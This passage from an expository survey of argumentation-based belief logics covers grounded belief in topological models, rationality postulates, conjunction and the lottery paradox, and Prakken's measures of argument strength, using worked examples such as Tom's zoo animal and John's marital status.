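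There are three worlds, one for each animal. "It can fly" is the set {pterosaur, bat}, and "it is not a mammal" is the set {penguin, pterosaur}. Tom can construct all eight sets of worlds from his evidence. For instance, nobody told him that the animal is a penguin or a bat, but he gets that set as the union of two reports. *Beliefs Based on Evidence and Argumentation* (Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada, 2018) lists the defeats in full.

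| Set | Which non-empty sets defeat it? | In the grounded extension? |
|---|---|---|
| {penguin, pterosaur, bat} | none | yes |
| {pterosaur, bat}: it can fly | none | yes |
| {penguin, pterosaur}: it is not a mammal | none | yes |
| {penguin, bat}: it is not a pterosaur | {pterosaur} | no |
| {penguin} | {pterosaur}, {bat}, {pterosaur, bat} | no |
| {bat} | {penguin}, {pterosaur}, {penguin, pterosaur} | no |
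| {pterosaur} | {penguin}, {bat}, {penguin, bat} | no |
| the empty set | all of them | no |

The two trusted reports defeat the claims they conflict with, and those claims do not defeat them in return. "It can fly" defeats "it is a penguin", and "it is not a mammal" defeats "it is a bat". "It is a pterosaur" and "it is a penguin or a bat" defeat each other.

Tom finds the grounded extension in rounds. In the first, he accepts the three sets that nothing defeats. In the second, he checks what these sets defend, and the only interesting candidate is {pterosaur}. He can counter two of its defeaters, since "it can fly" defeats {penguin} and "it is not a mammal" defeats {bat}. But only {pterosaur} defeats {penguin, bat}, and he has not accepted {pterosaur}. So he adds nothing, and the grounded extension consists of the three sets from the first round.

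Tom therefore believes that the animal can fly and that it is not a mammal. He does not believe it is a pterosaur, because no set in the grounded extension lies inside {pterosaur}. He also does not believe that it is not a pterosaur.

With evidence-based belief, Tom would learn nothing from his colleagues and would believe only that the animal is a penguin, a pterosaur or a bat. An argument must share a world with every other argument, including {penguin}, {pterosaur} and {bat}, and only the set of all three worlds does. Even the reports from colleagues he really trusts would make no difference, because less trusted colleagues contradict each report.

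Tom's beliefs depend heavily on the draw between "it is a pterosaur" and "it is a penguin or a bat". The other defeats are the same in every row below.

| Which side wins? | Tom's most specific beliefs |
|---|---|
| neither | it can fly; it is not a mammal |
| "it is a pterosaur" | it is a pterosaur |
| "it is a penguin or a bat" | it can fly; it is not a mammal; it is not a pterosaur |

In the last row, any two of Tom's beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. This matters for how much consistency the model guarantees.

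The model does not explain where the defeats come from. With three worlds there are only six conflicts between non-empty sets, so Tom could settle each one by hand. With ten worlds and equally detailed evidence there would be 28,501 conflicts. Condition 2 settles some of them once others are settled, but Tom would still need a general method.

Probability can determine which sets of worlds defeat others. Suppose that one set defeats another exactly when the two share no world and the first is at least as probable as the second. The agent then has a grounded belief in exactly the propositions with a probability above one half. If Tom gives the pterosaur a probability of 50% and the other two animals 25% each, "it can fly" and "it is not a mammal" both have 75%, while "it is a pterosaur" has only 50%. His beliefs are then the same as in the original example. If he gives the pterosaur 40% and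 the others 30% each, he has the three beliefs in the last row. Not every model of this kind corresponds to a probability, so grounded belief is more general than belief in whatever has a probability above one half.

### Axioms and consistency

The axioms for grounded belief include principles D, 4 and 5 of KD45, so the agent never believes both A and not-A, and it always knows what it does and does not believe in this sense. The agent also believes every logical truth, believes A and B separately whenever it believes "A and B", and believes any sentence equivalent to one it believes.

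Tom's case shows why principle K does not hold. "It is not a mammal" is true in the same worlds as "if it can fly, it is a pterosaur". Tom therefore believes that the animal can fly, and that if it can fly it is a pterosaur, without believing that it is a pterosaur. For the same reason, he does not believe the conjunction of his two main beliefs.

These axioms are complete even for infinite sets of premises, which no system with finite proofs can achieve for Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's formula B(α, φ).

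The consistency guarantee has a simple proof. If an agent believed two incompatible propositions, the grounded extension would contain a subset of each. These subsets would have no world in common, so at least one would defeat the other, but the grounded extension never contains two sets when one defeats the other. The proof covers only pairs of beliefs, as the last row of Tom's table shows.

The step-by-step logic does not provide even this. Suppose the clerk accepts an argument from a register that Harry was born in Bermuda, and one from his accent that he was born in Europe. She implicitly believes that he was not born in both, but has not built an argument from this belief. In propositional logic, "he was born in Bermuda" and "he was born in Europe" do not contradict each other, so neither argument defeats the other and she believes both conclusions. A topological model would contain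 no world in which Harry was born in both places, so the two sets of worlds would conflict and she could not believe both.

Shi and colleagues extend the language to express whether an argument is correct, meaning that its set contains the real world. An agent has a correctly grounded belief in P if some set in the grounded extension lies inside P and contains the real world. A grounded belief can be true without being correctly grounded. For example, if Tom's only evidence is one report that the animal is a penguin, but it is a pterosaur, his belief that it is not a mammal is true, but his argument, that it is a penguin, is incorrect. The extended language has a complete set of axioms, one of which expresses that every evidence-based belief is a grounded belief.

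### Fully grounded belief

Shi describes a tension between believing more and believing more consistently. Grounded belief lets the agent believe more but with less consistency, and evidence-based belief does the reverse. Shi's dissertation looks for a compromise, full-support belief, that is fully consistent but less demanding than evidence-based belief. *Logic of Justified Beliefs Based on Argumentation* (2023) compares grounded belief and fully grounded belief with evidence-based belief on whether the agent believes the conjunctions of its beliefs, how consistent the beliefs are, and how demanding each notion is.

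One can define this intermediate kind of belief by applying the test for evidence-based belief inside the grounded extension. The agent believes P if it can strengthen every set in the grounded extension into a set that supports P and is also in the grounded extension.

An agent that believes P and believes Q in this sense also believes "P and Q", because it can strengthen any set in the grounded extension into an accepted set inside P, and then strengthen that one into an accepted set inside Q. The result lies inside both P and Q. Repeating this for any finite number of beliefs always leaves a non-empty set, so no finite number of beliefs can contradict each other.

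The astronomer still believes her answer by this test, because she can strengthen every set she accepts into her own argument. Evidence-based belief does not allow her to believe it. But Tom again does not believe that the animal can fly. To believe it, he would have to strengthen "it is not a mammal" into an accepted set that supports flight, and the only non-empty candidate is {pterosaur}, which he doesn't accept. He would believe only that the animal is one of the three.

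This treatment of Tom seems too cautious. His trusted colleagues do not contradict each other, and the evidence against each is weaker than what they told him. The requirement helps when one argument clearly beats its rivals, as with the astronomer, but it helps less when an agent has several good arguments that it is unwilling to combine.

### One question at a time

Another way to connect arguments with worlds is to relate each defeat to a question. Shi and Smets, in *Beliefs supported by Arguments*, still treat arguments as points and assign each one a non-empty set of worlds as its content. They aim to define belief directly from arguments, which Grossi and van der Hoek do not do. One argument can defeat another on the question of whether P is true only if one of them supports P and the other supports not-P. Shi and Smets call such arguments binary.

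The model also requires that a dispute over P be the same as a dispute over not-P. And if one argument defeats another on a claim, the first must also defeat the second on any stronger claim that the second supports.

In their example, three people argue about a blurry picture of an animal. One says it has wings, so it is a bird. Another says it looks like a bat, so it is a mammal and not a bird. The third says it looks like a pterosaur, so it is a reptile and neither a bird nor a mammal. The bat and pterosaur arguments both defeat the bird argument on whether the animal is a bird. They defeat each other on whether it is a mammal and on whether it is a reptile.

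The agent believes P if some argument for P belongs to an admissible set on that question, and no argument for not-P does. It believes that the animal is not a bird, because nothing defeats the bat and pterosaur arguments on that question and nothing defends the bird argument against them. It has no opinion on whether the animal is a mammal or whether it is a reptile, because the bat and pterosaur arguments can each defend themselves on both questions.

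"It is not a bird" is a floating conclusion, since it follows from either of two arguments that the agent cannot choose between. The agent reaches it here without a special rule, because the bat and pterosaur arguments agree on the question at issue. With a single relation of defeat, the two arguments would defeat each other and the grounded extension would be empty.

But the model makes all such conclusions too easy to reach. In Horty's yacht example, letters from your brother and sister disagree about which parent is leaving you money, but both imply that you will inherit something. Because two arguments on the same side of a question cannot defeat each other on it, neither letter counts against the other on whether you will inherit. With no other arguments, you would have to believe that you will. The model cannot represent the suspicion that a disagreement between witnesses discredits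 them both.

As with grounded belief, the agent may believe P and believe Q without believing their conjunction. It settles each question separately, and it may have an argument that defends itself on P and another that defends itself on Q but no argument for both.

### Undercuts and lost reasons

That suspicion about the witnesses is an undercut, and undercuts are the main thing a model loses when it treats arguments as sets of worlds. By condition 1, one set can defeat another only if they have no world in common. But an undercut is normally compatible with the conclusion it casts doubt on. For example, Harry can be British even if his parents were aliens.

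Suppose the clerk's evidence consists of two sets, the worlds in which Harry is British and the worlds in which his parents were aliens. These sets overlap, as do all the non-empty sets she can construct from them, so none defeats another. She therefore believes that his parents were aliens and still believes that Harry is British, although the news about his parents should have made her drop that belief.

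She inferred "Harry is British" from his birth in Bermuda, so arguably only his birthplace should count as evidence. In that case the set includes worlds in which he is not British, so it does not support the conclusion. A set supports a proposition only if the proposition is true in every world in the set. Every argument in these models is therefore strict, and the only uncertainty is whether to trust the evidence. The modeller makes the defeasible inference from birthplace to nationality before building the model, when deciding what to count as evidence.

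The clerk can get around this by treating the birthplace argument as the set of worlds in which the Bermuda rule applies and Harry is British, and the parents argument as the set in which his parents were aliens and the rule does not apply. These sets share no world, so the parents argument can defeat the birthplace argument, and she then correctly has no opinion about whether Harry is British. But this is the approach that makes every step strict and adds the premise that things are normal. It turns the undercut into a disagreement about whether the rule applies, and somebody still has to stipulate that the parents argument wins.

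Models in which arguments are points avoid the problem, at least when defeat is not tied to a question, because any argument can defeat any other. Grossi and van der Hoek can record that the parents argument defeats the birthplace argument, but not why, since neither argument has a step for the other to attack.

Representing arguments as sets of worlds also merges arguments that a believer would want to keep apart. In the zoo example, some of Tom's colleagues say that the animal is a pterosaur, and he can also infer this from the two reports that he trusts. These reasons are different, since he would lose only the first if he learned that those colleagues had been joking. But both correspond to the set {pterosaur}, so they are a single argument in the model.

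The same merging makes the agent an ideal reasoner. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* describes her as "a powerful logician" who generates the whole topology from her evidence, so she has already combined everything that can be combined. Such a model cannot represent the passport clerk who knows Harry's birthplace and the statute but has never put them together.

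## Whether argument-based beliefs must be consistent and closed under logic

An agent that has not combined its arguments can have beliefs that cannot all be true, like the clerk who believes that Harry was born in Bermuda and also believes that he was born in Europe. Whether this is a fault depends on what we should require of a set of accepted conclusions.

### The four postulates

In *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, Caminada and Amgoud (2007) propose requirements they call rationality postulates. They state the first three below as postulates and prove that their system satisfies the fourth. Later work lists all four together.

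- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows by strict steps from the accepted conclusions taken together.
- Closure under strict steps: if a sentence follows by strict steps from accepted conclusions, it is an accepted conclusion too.
- Closure under subarguments: an agent that accepts an argument accepts all its subarguments.

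Indirect consistency implies direct consistency. Closure under strict steps and direct consistency together imply indirect consistency, because if strict steps led from the accepted conclusions to a contradiction, closure would make both contradictory statements accepted conclusions.

Caminada and Amgoud have the users of reasoning software in mind. Suppose a user gives a program the rule that every married man has a wife, and the program concludes that John is married but not that he has a wife. The user then has to infer that John has a wife without the program's help. If the program also concludes that John is a bachelor, a user who draws the obvious consequences reaches a contradiction.

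Some existing systems did this. In one example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married and therefore has a wife. He also often goes out until late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor and therefore has no wife. The two arguments about the wife defeat each other, but nothing attacks the conclusions that he is married and that he is a bachelor, so the system accepts both. It lacks the reversed rules, such as "if John has no wife, he is not married". Caminada and Amgoud add the reversed form of every strict rule, which gives the system arguments against both conclusions.

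An earlier remedy widened the definition of conflict. In one system, two arguments conflict if strict rules lead from their conclusions to a contradiction. This handles the John example, but Caminada and Amgoud construct a case in which four conclusions contradict a known fact only when taken together. No two of the arguments conflict, so the system accepts them all.

### The neighbour's three beliefs

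Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic has the same weakness. It allows every valid strict step, but the argument that uses the step may be missing. Suppose John's neighbour has seen the ring and heard him come home late. She accepts the rules for inferring marriage from the ring and bachelorhood from late nights, and she has considered three arguments.

- The ring argument: John wears a ring, so he is presumably married.
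- The nights argument: John is often out late, so he is presumably a bachelor.
- A one-line argument that John is not both married and a bachelor.

In the 2021 logic, two conclusions conflict only if they cannot both be true. Any two of the neighbour's three conclusions are consistent in propositional logic, but all three together are not. So none of her arguments defeats another, the grounded extension contains all three arguments, and she believes all three conclusions. Her beliefs satisfy direct consistency but neither indirect consistency nor closure.

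The 2020 logic defined conflict more narrowly, and Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel point out that its agent could therefore even believe a single self-contradictory sentence. The 2021 definition rules this out, but it still compares only two conclusions at a time.

The neighbour then combines the ring argument with the belief that John is not both married and a bachelor, and concludes by a strict step that he is not a bachelor. This is the no-bachelor argument. Later she constructs the not-married argument, which starts from the late nights and concludes in the same way that he is not married. Her beliefs about John's marital status change as follows.

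| Arguments considered | Beliefs under restricted rebuttal | Beliefs under unrestricted rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| the first three | married; a bachelor; not both | married; a bachelor; not both |
| also the no-bachelor argument | married; not a bachelor; not both | married; not both |
| also the not-married argument | not both | not both |

In the second row, the no-bachelor argument defeats the nights argument. Under restricted rebuttal, the nights argument cannot defeat it in return, because the conclusion that John is not a bachelor comes from a strict step. The neighbour therefore accepts the no-bachelor argument. Under unrestricted rebuttal, the two defeat each other and she accepts neither. She still accepts the ring argument, which nothing defeats, so she believes that John is married and that he is not both married and a bachelor, without believing that he is not a bachelor.

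Her beliefs in the second row are consistent under either definition, but she has no good reason for them. The evidence for the two sides is equally strong in this logic, and she believes that John is married only because she thought of one combination before the other. If she had started with the other one, she would believe he is a bachelor.

In the third row, the no-bachelor argument defeats the nights argument and the not-married argument that depends on it. The not-married argument likewise defeats the ring argument and the no-bachelor argument that depends on it. All four now have a defeater, and the one-line argument defends none of them, so the grounded extension leaves them out. The neighbour suspends judgement about whether John is married, as she should have from the start.

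### When the postulates hold

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel prove two results about the 2021 logic. The first is that direct consistency holds however few arguments the agent has considered. Suppose an agent accepted two arguments with contradictory conclusions. They cannot both be strict, because the agent's basic beliefs would then be inconsistent. So at least one is defeasible, and the other defeats it. But the grounded extension never contains two arguments if one defeats the other.

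This proof needs unrestricted rebuttal. Suppose the neighbour has considered only two longer arguments. One goes from John's ring to the conclusion that he is married and so has a wife, and the other goes from his late nights to the conclusion that he is a bachelor and so has no wife. Both end in strict steps, so under restricted rebuttal neither can attack the other's conclusion, and she believes both that John has a wife and that he has none.

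Second, all four postulates hold if rebuttal is restricted and the agent is aware of every argument. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel derive this from a theorem about ASPIC+, which has the same structure in this case. Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, sketches why such theorems hold.

1. **Closure under subarguments.** Anything that defeats a part of an argument defeats the whole. If the agent can defend the whole against every defeater, it can therefore defend the part, and the grounded extension contains every argument it defends.
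2. **Closure under strict steps.** Suppose a sentence follows from the conclusions of some accepted arguments. An agent aware of every argument has the one that joins them by a strict step. Under restricted rebuttal nothing can attack that last step, so any defeater of the new argument defeats one of the accepted ones. The agent can already defend those.
3. **Direct consistency.** Suppose two accepted arguments contradict each other. One of them contains a defeasible step, so go back from its conclusion to the last such step. By reasoning backwards from the other argument's conclusion, the agent can construct an argument against the result of that step, as the neighbour did when she turned the ring into an objection to the nights argument. The grounded extension must contain something that defeats this new argument. But the new argument has no defeasible steps of its own, so whatever defeats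 it defeats one of the two accepted arguments, and the extension conflicts with itself.

Indirect consistency then follows from the second and third points.

The first postulate is the easiest to satisfy, because the agent needs only to be aware of the subarguments of every argument it has considered. Closure under strict steps is the hardest. Infinitely many sentences, including every logical truth, follow from any set of beliefs, so no agent with a finite awareness set can satisfy it. The agent could work out only the consequences that somebody asks about, as some software does, but Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel reply that it would still need all the arguments to evaluate the answer.

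Restricting rebuttal does not seem to be essential. Caminada and colleagues prove that the postulates hold for a version of ASPIC+ with unrestricted rebuttal, provided that the reasoner has all the arguments, uses the grounded extension, and can compare any two defeasible rules in strength. The last condition is trivial in the 2021 logic, which treats all defeasible rules alike. The grounded extension matters more, as an example that Caminada repeats shows. John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem, so each presumably will, but the tandem has only two seats. One argument is that John and Mary will ride, so Suzy won't. Under unrestricted rebuttal, the argument that Suzy will ride can defeat this one, and likewise for the other two riders. The three arguments that each person will ride can thus defend themselves as a group, and one preferred set includes all three. The grounded extension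 excludes arguments that are defended only by themselves or one another, so it contains no conclusion about who will ride.

### The cost of considering every argument

An agent that considered every argument would have serious trouble, although the second result makes full awareness look like an ideal that limited agents fall short of. Caminada gives an example in which John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. John's and Mary's arguments defeat each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a strict step leads from "there is sugar" and "there is no sugar" to "it will not rain". The resulting argument defeats the forecast. The grounded extension contains neither John's argument nor Mary's, so nothing in it defeats the argument against rain. The agent therefore gives up its belief that it will rain, even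 though the disagreement about the coffee has no bearing on the weather.

Forbidding strict steps from contradictory premises does not help, because the agent can infer "there is sugar or it will not rain" from "there is sugar", and then use "there is no sugar" to conclude that it will not rain. Using preferred sets preserves the forecast here, since every preferred set rejects either John or Mary, but Caminada shows that preferred sets fail when John and Mary each also say that they themselves are unreliable. The review adds two further postulates, non-interference and crash resistance, to rule out such effects.

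The logic of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel allows every strict step that is valid in classical propositional logic, so the same thing happens there. If the neighbour were aware of every argument, she could combine the conclusion that John is married with the conclusion that he is not, and derive the denial of anything she believes on a defeasible argument. Because of a ring and some late nights, she would lose her beliefs about the forecast, Harry's nationality and everything else she had reasonably presumed, and keep only what her basic beliefs already imply. The remaining beliefs would be consistent and closed, but no one would want to reason like this. The real neighbour has better beliefs because she never thinks of these arguments.

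So an agent needs enough arguments to notice its real conflicts, but not the arguments that would spread those conflicts everywhere. This may be possible. According to *A Dialectical Formalisation of Preferred Subtheories Reasoning Under Resource Bounds*, by van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, a form of argumentation based on classical logic satisfies consistency and keeps conflicts from spreading, without assuming that reasoners are logically omniscient.

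### Believing what your own information rules out

An agent's two sorts of belief can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a sudoku solver implicitly believes the rules and the clues, which together imply that the corner contains a 7. A friend who is usually right says it contains a 4. The solver accepts the rule that what this friend says is presumably true, and has considered only the argument from the friend's remark. The solver's argument-based belief that the corner contains a 4 then contradicts the implicit beliefs.

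The corner is a 7 in every open world, so the solver implicitly believes that it is not a 4. But the solver also implicitly believes that the friend said it is a 4, so the friend's argument, which rests on that premise, enters the framework. Nothing in the framework defeats it. The solver therefore believes, on the basis of the friend's argument, that the corner is a 4, even though the solver's own information implies that it is not.

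Direct consistency allows this, because it applies only to the conclusions of accepted arguments, and the solver has no argument that the corner is not a 4. Once the solver works out the chain of eliminations, that strict argument defeats the friend's argument, which cannot defeat it in return. The solver then believes that the corner is a 7.

Admitting an argument to the framework only if its conclusion is true in some open world would rule out the conflict by definition, but it would also bring logical omniscience back into the part of the logic meant to avoid it. The solver would never believe in the 4, but would reject the friend's argument because of a solution that nobody has yet found. A solver could then check any guess by asking whether a trustworthy friend's support for it was enough for belief.

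I think most people would regard the solver as a reasonable person who has not finished the puzzle. The clerk, who hears from a completely reliable source that Harry is not British and still believes that he is, seems much less reasonable. Yet the two cases have the same form in the logic. The solver needs a long chain of eliminations to find the conflict, while the clerk needs only to take in what she heard. The logic does not measure this difference in work, so a modeller has to decide which arguments a person in the clerk's position could hardly have missed, and put them in her awareness set.

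Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel find the failure of indirect consistency more worrying than the failure of closure, but they think that reasonable agents, if not fully rational ones, can have indirectly inconsistent beliefs as long as no two directly contradict each other. They also note that the agent never ends up believing everything, which limits the damage. They leave open whether some condition would guarantee indirect consistency while keeping awareness sets finite, and whether an agent can always recover it by some sequence of actions. The neighbour could recover it with two further arguments, but this may not work in general, because each new argument brings a new conclusion that may conflict with something else.

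The logic therefore seems fair as a description of people who are still thinking. It is less satisfactory as advice. A person who notices that three of their beliefs cannot all be true has a reason to reconsider them, even before finding an argument against any one of them, but in the logic, noticing this makes no difference until the agent constructs such an argument.

### Conjunctions and the lottery

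The neighbour and the solver would change their beliefs if they reasoned more, but Tom would not. He believes that the new animal at the zoo can fly and that it is not a mammal, but not that both are true. He has already combined all his evidence, and his arguments include "It is a pterosaur", which he has considered and not accepted. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* uses this example to argue that an agent can fail to believe a conjunction without reasoning badly. On this view, combining evidence and forming beliefs are separate processes, and the rule that lets us join two propositions applies to combining evidence, not to forming beliefs. The argument follows the philosopher Richard Foley, who made a similar division in discussing the lottery paradox.

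The paradox, which goes back to Henry Kyburg, arises in lotteries like the one behind Prakken's weak rebuttal. If a fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, which seems enough to believe that it will lose. But if you also believe the conjunction of any beliefs you hold, you believe that every ticket will lose, although you know that one will win.

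An agent that satisfies all four postulates avoids the contradiction by giving up its beliefs about single tickets. Suppose that for each ticket, the agent has an argument that the ticket will presumably lose. For any one ticket, the arguments about the other 999 and the fact that one ticket wins can be combined by a strict step into an argument that this ticket wins. Every ticket's argument therefore has a defeater, just as the ring and nights arguments did, and the grounded extension contains none of them. The agent has no opinion about whether its own ticket will lose, even if there are a million tickets. Many people would find this harder to accept than giving up the conjunction. Prakken, in *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, concludes from such examples that it can be rational to accept indirectly inconsistent beliefs, and proposes a variant of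 ASPIC+ that keeps direct consistency but only restricted forms of closure under strict rules and indirect consistency.

Tom's case has the same structure as a lottery with three tickets. He doesn't accept the overlap of his two main beliefs because the argument "it is a penguin or a bat" defeats it. A lemma in *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* shows that whenever an agent accepts two sets but not their overlap, some third set defeats the overlap and has worlds in common with everything the agent accepts. Any two of these three sets overlap, and the three overlaps exclude one another, as penguin, pterosaur and bat do. These overlaps are the tickets, and each set leaves out one of them. "It can fly" leaves out the penguin, "it is not a mammal" leaves out the bat, and "it is a penguin or a bat" leaves out the pterosaur.

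Under some conditions, belief is closed under conjunction. One is that every conflict is a draw, as with evidence-based belief. Another is that defeat is transitive, so that if one set defeats a second and the second defeats a third, the first defeats the third. Transitivity is a severe condition because it rules out draws. If two non-empty sets defeated each other, each would also defeat itself, which is not allowed in the model. A weaker condition requires transitivity only when the first and third sets conflict. It holds whenever probabilities determine which sets defeat which, but it does not guarantee closure under conjunction, since two propositions can each be more likely than not while their conjunction is unlikely.

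### How far probability excuses the failure

If belief requires only a probability above one half, the conjunction of just two beliefs can be improbable. Two propositions with a probability of 51% each may have a conjunction with a probability of only 2%, so it would be unreasonable to require someone who believes both to believe the conjunction. If grounded beliefs were all more likely true than false, Tom would therefore have a good excuse for not believing the conjunction of two things he believes.

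The same excuse does not work for the neighbour. She is certain that John is not both married and a bachelor, so the probabilities of the two add up to at most 100% and cannot both be above 50%. At least one of her beliefs was therefore too weakly supported to hold, whether or not beliefs must be closed under conjunction. Someone who believes of each lottery ticket that it will lose does not make this mistake, since each of those beliefs is very probable.

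The excuse also doesn't cover every case of grounded belief, because the axioms allow some patterns of belief in which the beliefs can't all be more likely true than false. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of seven suspects is guilty, and has seven beliefs that each narrow the field to three suspects: 1, 2 or 3; 1, 4 or 5; 1, 6 or 7; 2, 4 or 6; 2, 5 or 7; 3, 4 or 7; and 3, 5 or 6. Any two of these have exactly one suspect in common, so no two contradict each other, and *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* shows how to construct a model for any such pattern. But each suspect appears in three of the seven beliefs, so the beliefs' probabilities add up to 300%, an average of about 43%, and at least one belief is more likely false than true. The lottery therefore wouldn't justify the detective in refusing to conjoin these beliefs, because the beliefs themselves are doubtful.

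### The case for conjoining beliefs

The main worry about giving up the rule of conjunction, as Foley describes it, is that we might lose "some of our most powerful argumentative and deliberative tools". One way to criticise people is to show that their beliefs lead to a contradiction. This criticism fails if they can answer that they believe each claim separately but never all of them together. Caminada and Amgoud's software users would have a similar problem, since they could not safely combine two of the program's conclusions. Plans also depend on several beliefs at once. A keeper deciding whether a cage for Tom's animal needs both a roof and a nesting box must be able to rely on two beliefs together, that the animal flies and that it lays eggs.

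Foley thinks the worry is misplaced, because we can keep the rule for deductive reasoning, where we suppose that some premises are true and see what follows, without using it to decide what to believe. This answers part of the objection, since we can still show that a set of claims is contradictory by supposing them all true, and so prove that at least one is false. But the contradiction doesn't show which beliefs to give up, if any, and the keeper still can't work out from it what to build.

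A better answer is that conjunction becomes less reliable as more beliefs are combined. Makinson concludes from the lottery that the rule is unreliable in uncertain inference, but partly defends it as a "lossy" rule. The loss is limited because the chance that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If each belief has a probability of 95%, a conjunction of two has a probability of at least 90%, and a conjunction of ten has a probability of at least 50%. With twenty, the lower bound is zero. An agent with a high standard for belief can therefore safely combine a few beliefs at a time, which is enough for most plans and most criticism. Grounded belief sets no such standard, so combining even two beliefs may be unsafe.

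The preface paradox, which Makinson also discusses, shows why a high standard does not remove the problem completely. An author believes every claim in a long book after checking each one carefully, but also believes that the book contains a mistake, since long books usually do. These beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson looks for criteria for when it is reasonable to keep such a set. The neighbour can restore consistency by giving up two doubtful beliefs about John. The author could do so by suspending judgement on every claim in the book, but would then give up hundreds of well-checked beliefs to avoid one or two false ones.

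## Other ways of dividing and measuring argument strength

An author who had to give up a few claims from a long book would start with those with the weakest arguments. The grounded extension doesn't help with this choice, because it only separates the arguments an agent accepts from the rest. Several researchers measure strength more finely, and some divide it differently from the three layers of support, dialectic and evaluation.

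### Logical, dialectical and rhetorical strength

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* (2021), Prakken starts from Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. He divides logical strength into two parts, which gives four kinds of argument strength.

| Prakken's term | What it measures | Counterpart in the three layers |
|---|---|---|
| inferential strength (logical) | how well the premises support the conclusion, taking the argument alone | support layer |
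| contextual strength (logical) | how well the conclusion stands up among all the relevant arguments | dialectic and evaluative layers together |
| dialectical strength | how well the argument can withstand attacks in a discussion that is still open | none |
| rhetorical strength | how well the argument persuades an audience | none |

The word "dialectic" therefore has two meanings. The dialectic layer determines which existing arguments defeat which others. Prakken assigns this to contextual strength, because it works out the consequences of a fixed body of information. His dialectical strength concerns attacks still to come, since people in a critical discussion can introduce new arguments.

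An argument can be dialectically stronger than another but rhetorically weaker. Prakken gives the example of two arguments that a student may not retake an exam. In the short one, this follows directly from the student having missed too many lectures. In the long one, the absences show that the student made too little effort, and the conclusion follows from that. An opponent can attack either the conclusion or the inference of each defeasible step. If nobody disputes the absences, the short argument has two targets and the long one has four, so the short one is dialectically stronger. But if the audience accepts that lazy students may not retake exams, and has never heard of a rule about attendance, the long argument has more in common with what they believe and is more persuasive. Prakken notes that many decision-makers justify their decisions as sparsely as possible to reduce the chance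 of a successful appeal.

A shorter argument may not give an agent more reason to believe its conclusion. Someone could merge a chain of twenty doubtful steps into a single rule from the first premise to the last conclusion, which would cut the targets for attack from forty to two without improving the evidence. The objection that the merged rule is a bad one belongs in the support layer.

Rhetorical strength matters even less for what an agent ought to believe, but researchers can easily confuse it with the other kinds. Prakken's example is an evaluation of Debater, a computer system that debates. Twenty people rated whether the first speaker gave "a decent performance", but it is unclear whether they were judging logic, defence or persuasion, or whether they all judged the same thing.

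### Counting the ways an argument can fail

Prakken's 2024 paper measures dialectical strength with a game. The game starts with a background set of all the arguments that might come up, and rules for which of them the players may add. An attacker adds arguments that lower the status of a particular argument, for instance from accepted to undecided. A defender then adds arguments that restore it, and so on. The player who makes the last move wins, and the modeller can limit the number of moves.

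Prakken first compares two arguments by their contextual strength. With the grounded extension, an accepted argument is stronger than an undecided one, which is stronger than a rejected one. If they tie, the argument with fewer defeat points is stronger. A defeat point is a smallest set of targets such that the opponent can open a winning game by attacking all of them.

One objection to the argument that Harry is British because of his birthplace is that his parents were aliens, and the archivist replies that the record of them is unreliable. If his birthplace is certain and the opponent has an unanswerable attack available against every target, the birthplace argument has four defeat points, two in its own step and two in the archivist's. If the reply were instead a strict proof from certain premises that his parents were not aliens, only the first two would remain. The agent believes that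 Harry is British in both cases, on the same argument, and the three layers do not show that the belief is more fragile in the first case.

The length of the game matters too. If the opponent has one possible objection and the defender can answer it decisively, the objection counts as a weakness in a one-move game but not in a longer one.

Counting defeat points can make an argument rate as weaker when it gains a second defender. Suppose a second expert also shows, independently and by a single defeasible step, that the record is unreliable. The opponent must now refute both experts to revive the objection, which is harder. But there are four ways to choose one target from each expert, so the argument that Harry is British now has six defeat points instead of four. The backup defence should make the belief more secure, but the measure misses this because it counts the ways the argument can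 fail without estimating how likely failure is.

A modeller must also decide which arguments might come up. The logic of Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel can express what an agent would believe after gaining a particular argument. One could therefore ask how many added arguments it would take to end a belief, though the logic does not itself define such a measure.

### Why most principles of strength fail

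Researchers who rank arguments usually justify their methods by general principles. Prakken tests eighteen principles from the literature against his measure, using Dung's definitions for contextual strength. Only one holds in general. According to this principle, in a framework without cycles, an argument with no undefeated objection anywhere in the chains of attack leading to it ranks above an argument whose only attacker is unattacked. Three more hold in special cases.

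Prakken's measure violates, for example, void precedence, the principle that an argument nothing attacks is stronger than any argument that something attacks. Suppose a doctor has given an unanswerable reply to the only possible objection to a diagnosis. Nothing can now lower the diagnosis's status, so it has no defeat points. A new conjecture that nobody has examined may have several. Prakken's measure therefore ranks the diagnosis above the conjecture, while void precedence does the opposite. Prakken's ranking seems better for deciding how firmly to hold a belief.

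Some of the principles contradict each other, so no measure could satisfy them all. Others depend only on the pattern of attacks and not on what might be added to it, or rest on the unstated assumption that all arguments have the same number of weak spots. Still others make an argument weaker the more attackers it has. Prakken rejects these because they would reward people who obstruct a discussion by making as many counterarguments as they can, including nonsensical ones.

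Because most of the principles were proposed without specifying what kind of strength they concern, their failures don't show that they are wrong. Prakken argues that most of them rest on intuitions rather than philosophical insights, so it is unclear why a measure should satisfy them. His choice to put contextual strength first explains some of the results. When he replaces Dung's definitions with a graded ranking, nine of the eighteen principles hold, mostly because the graded ranking already satisfies them.

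### What would two thirds mean?

Graded methods give each argument a number instead of sorting arguments into accepted and rejected. One simple rule sets an argument's value to 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' values). If D attacks C, C attacks A, and there are no other attacks, then D has value 1, C has 1/2, and A has 2/3.

- Nothing attacks D, so its value is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.
- D attacks C, so C has the value 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
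- C attacks A, so A has the value 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

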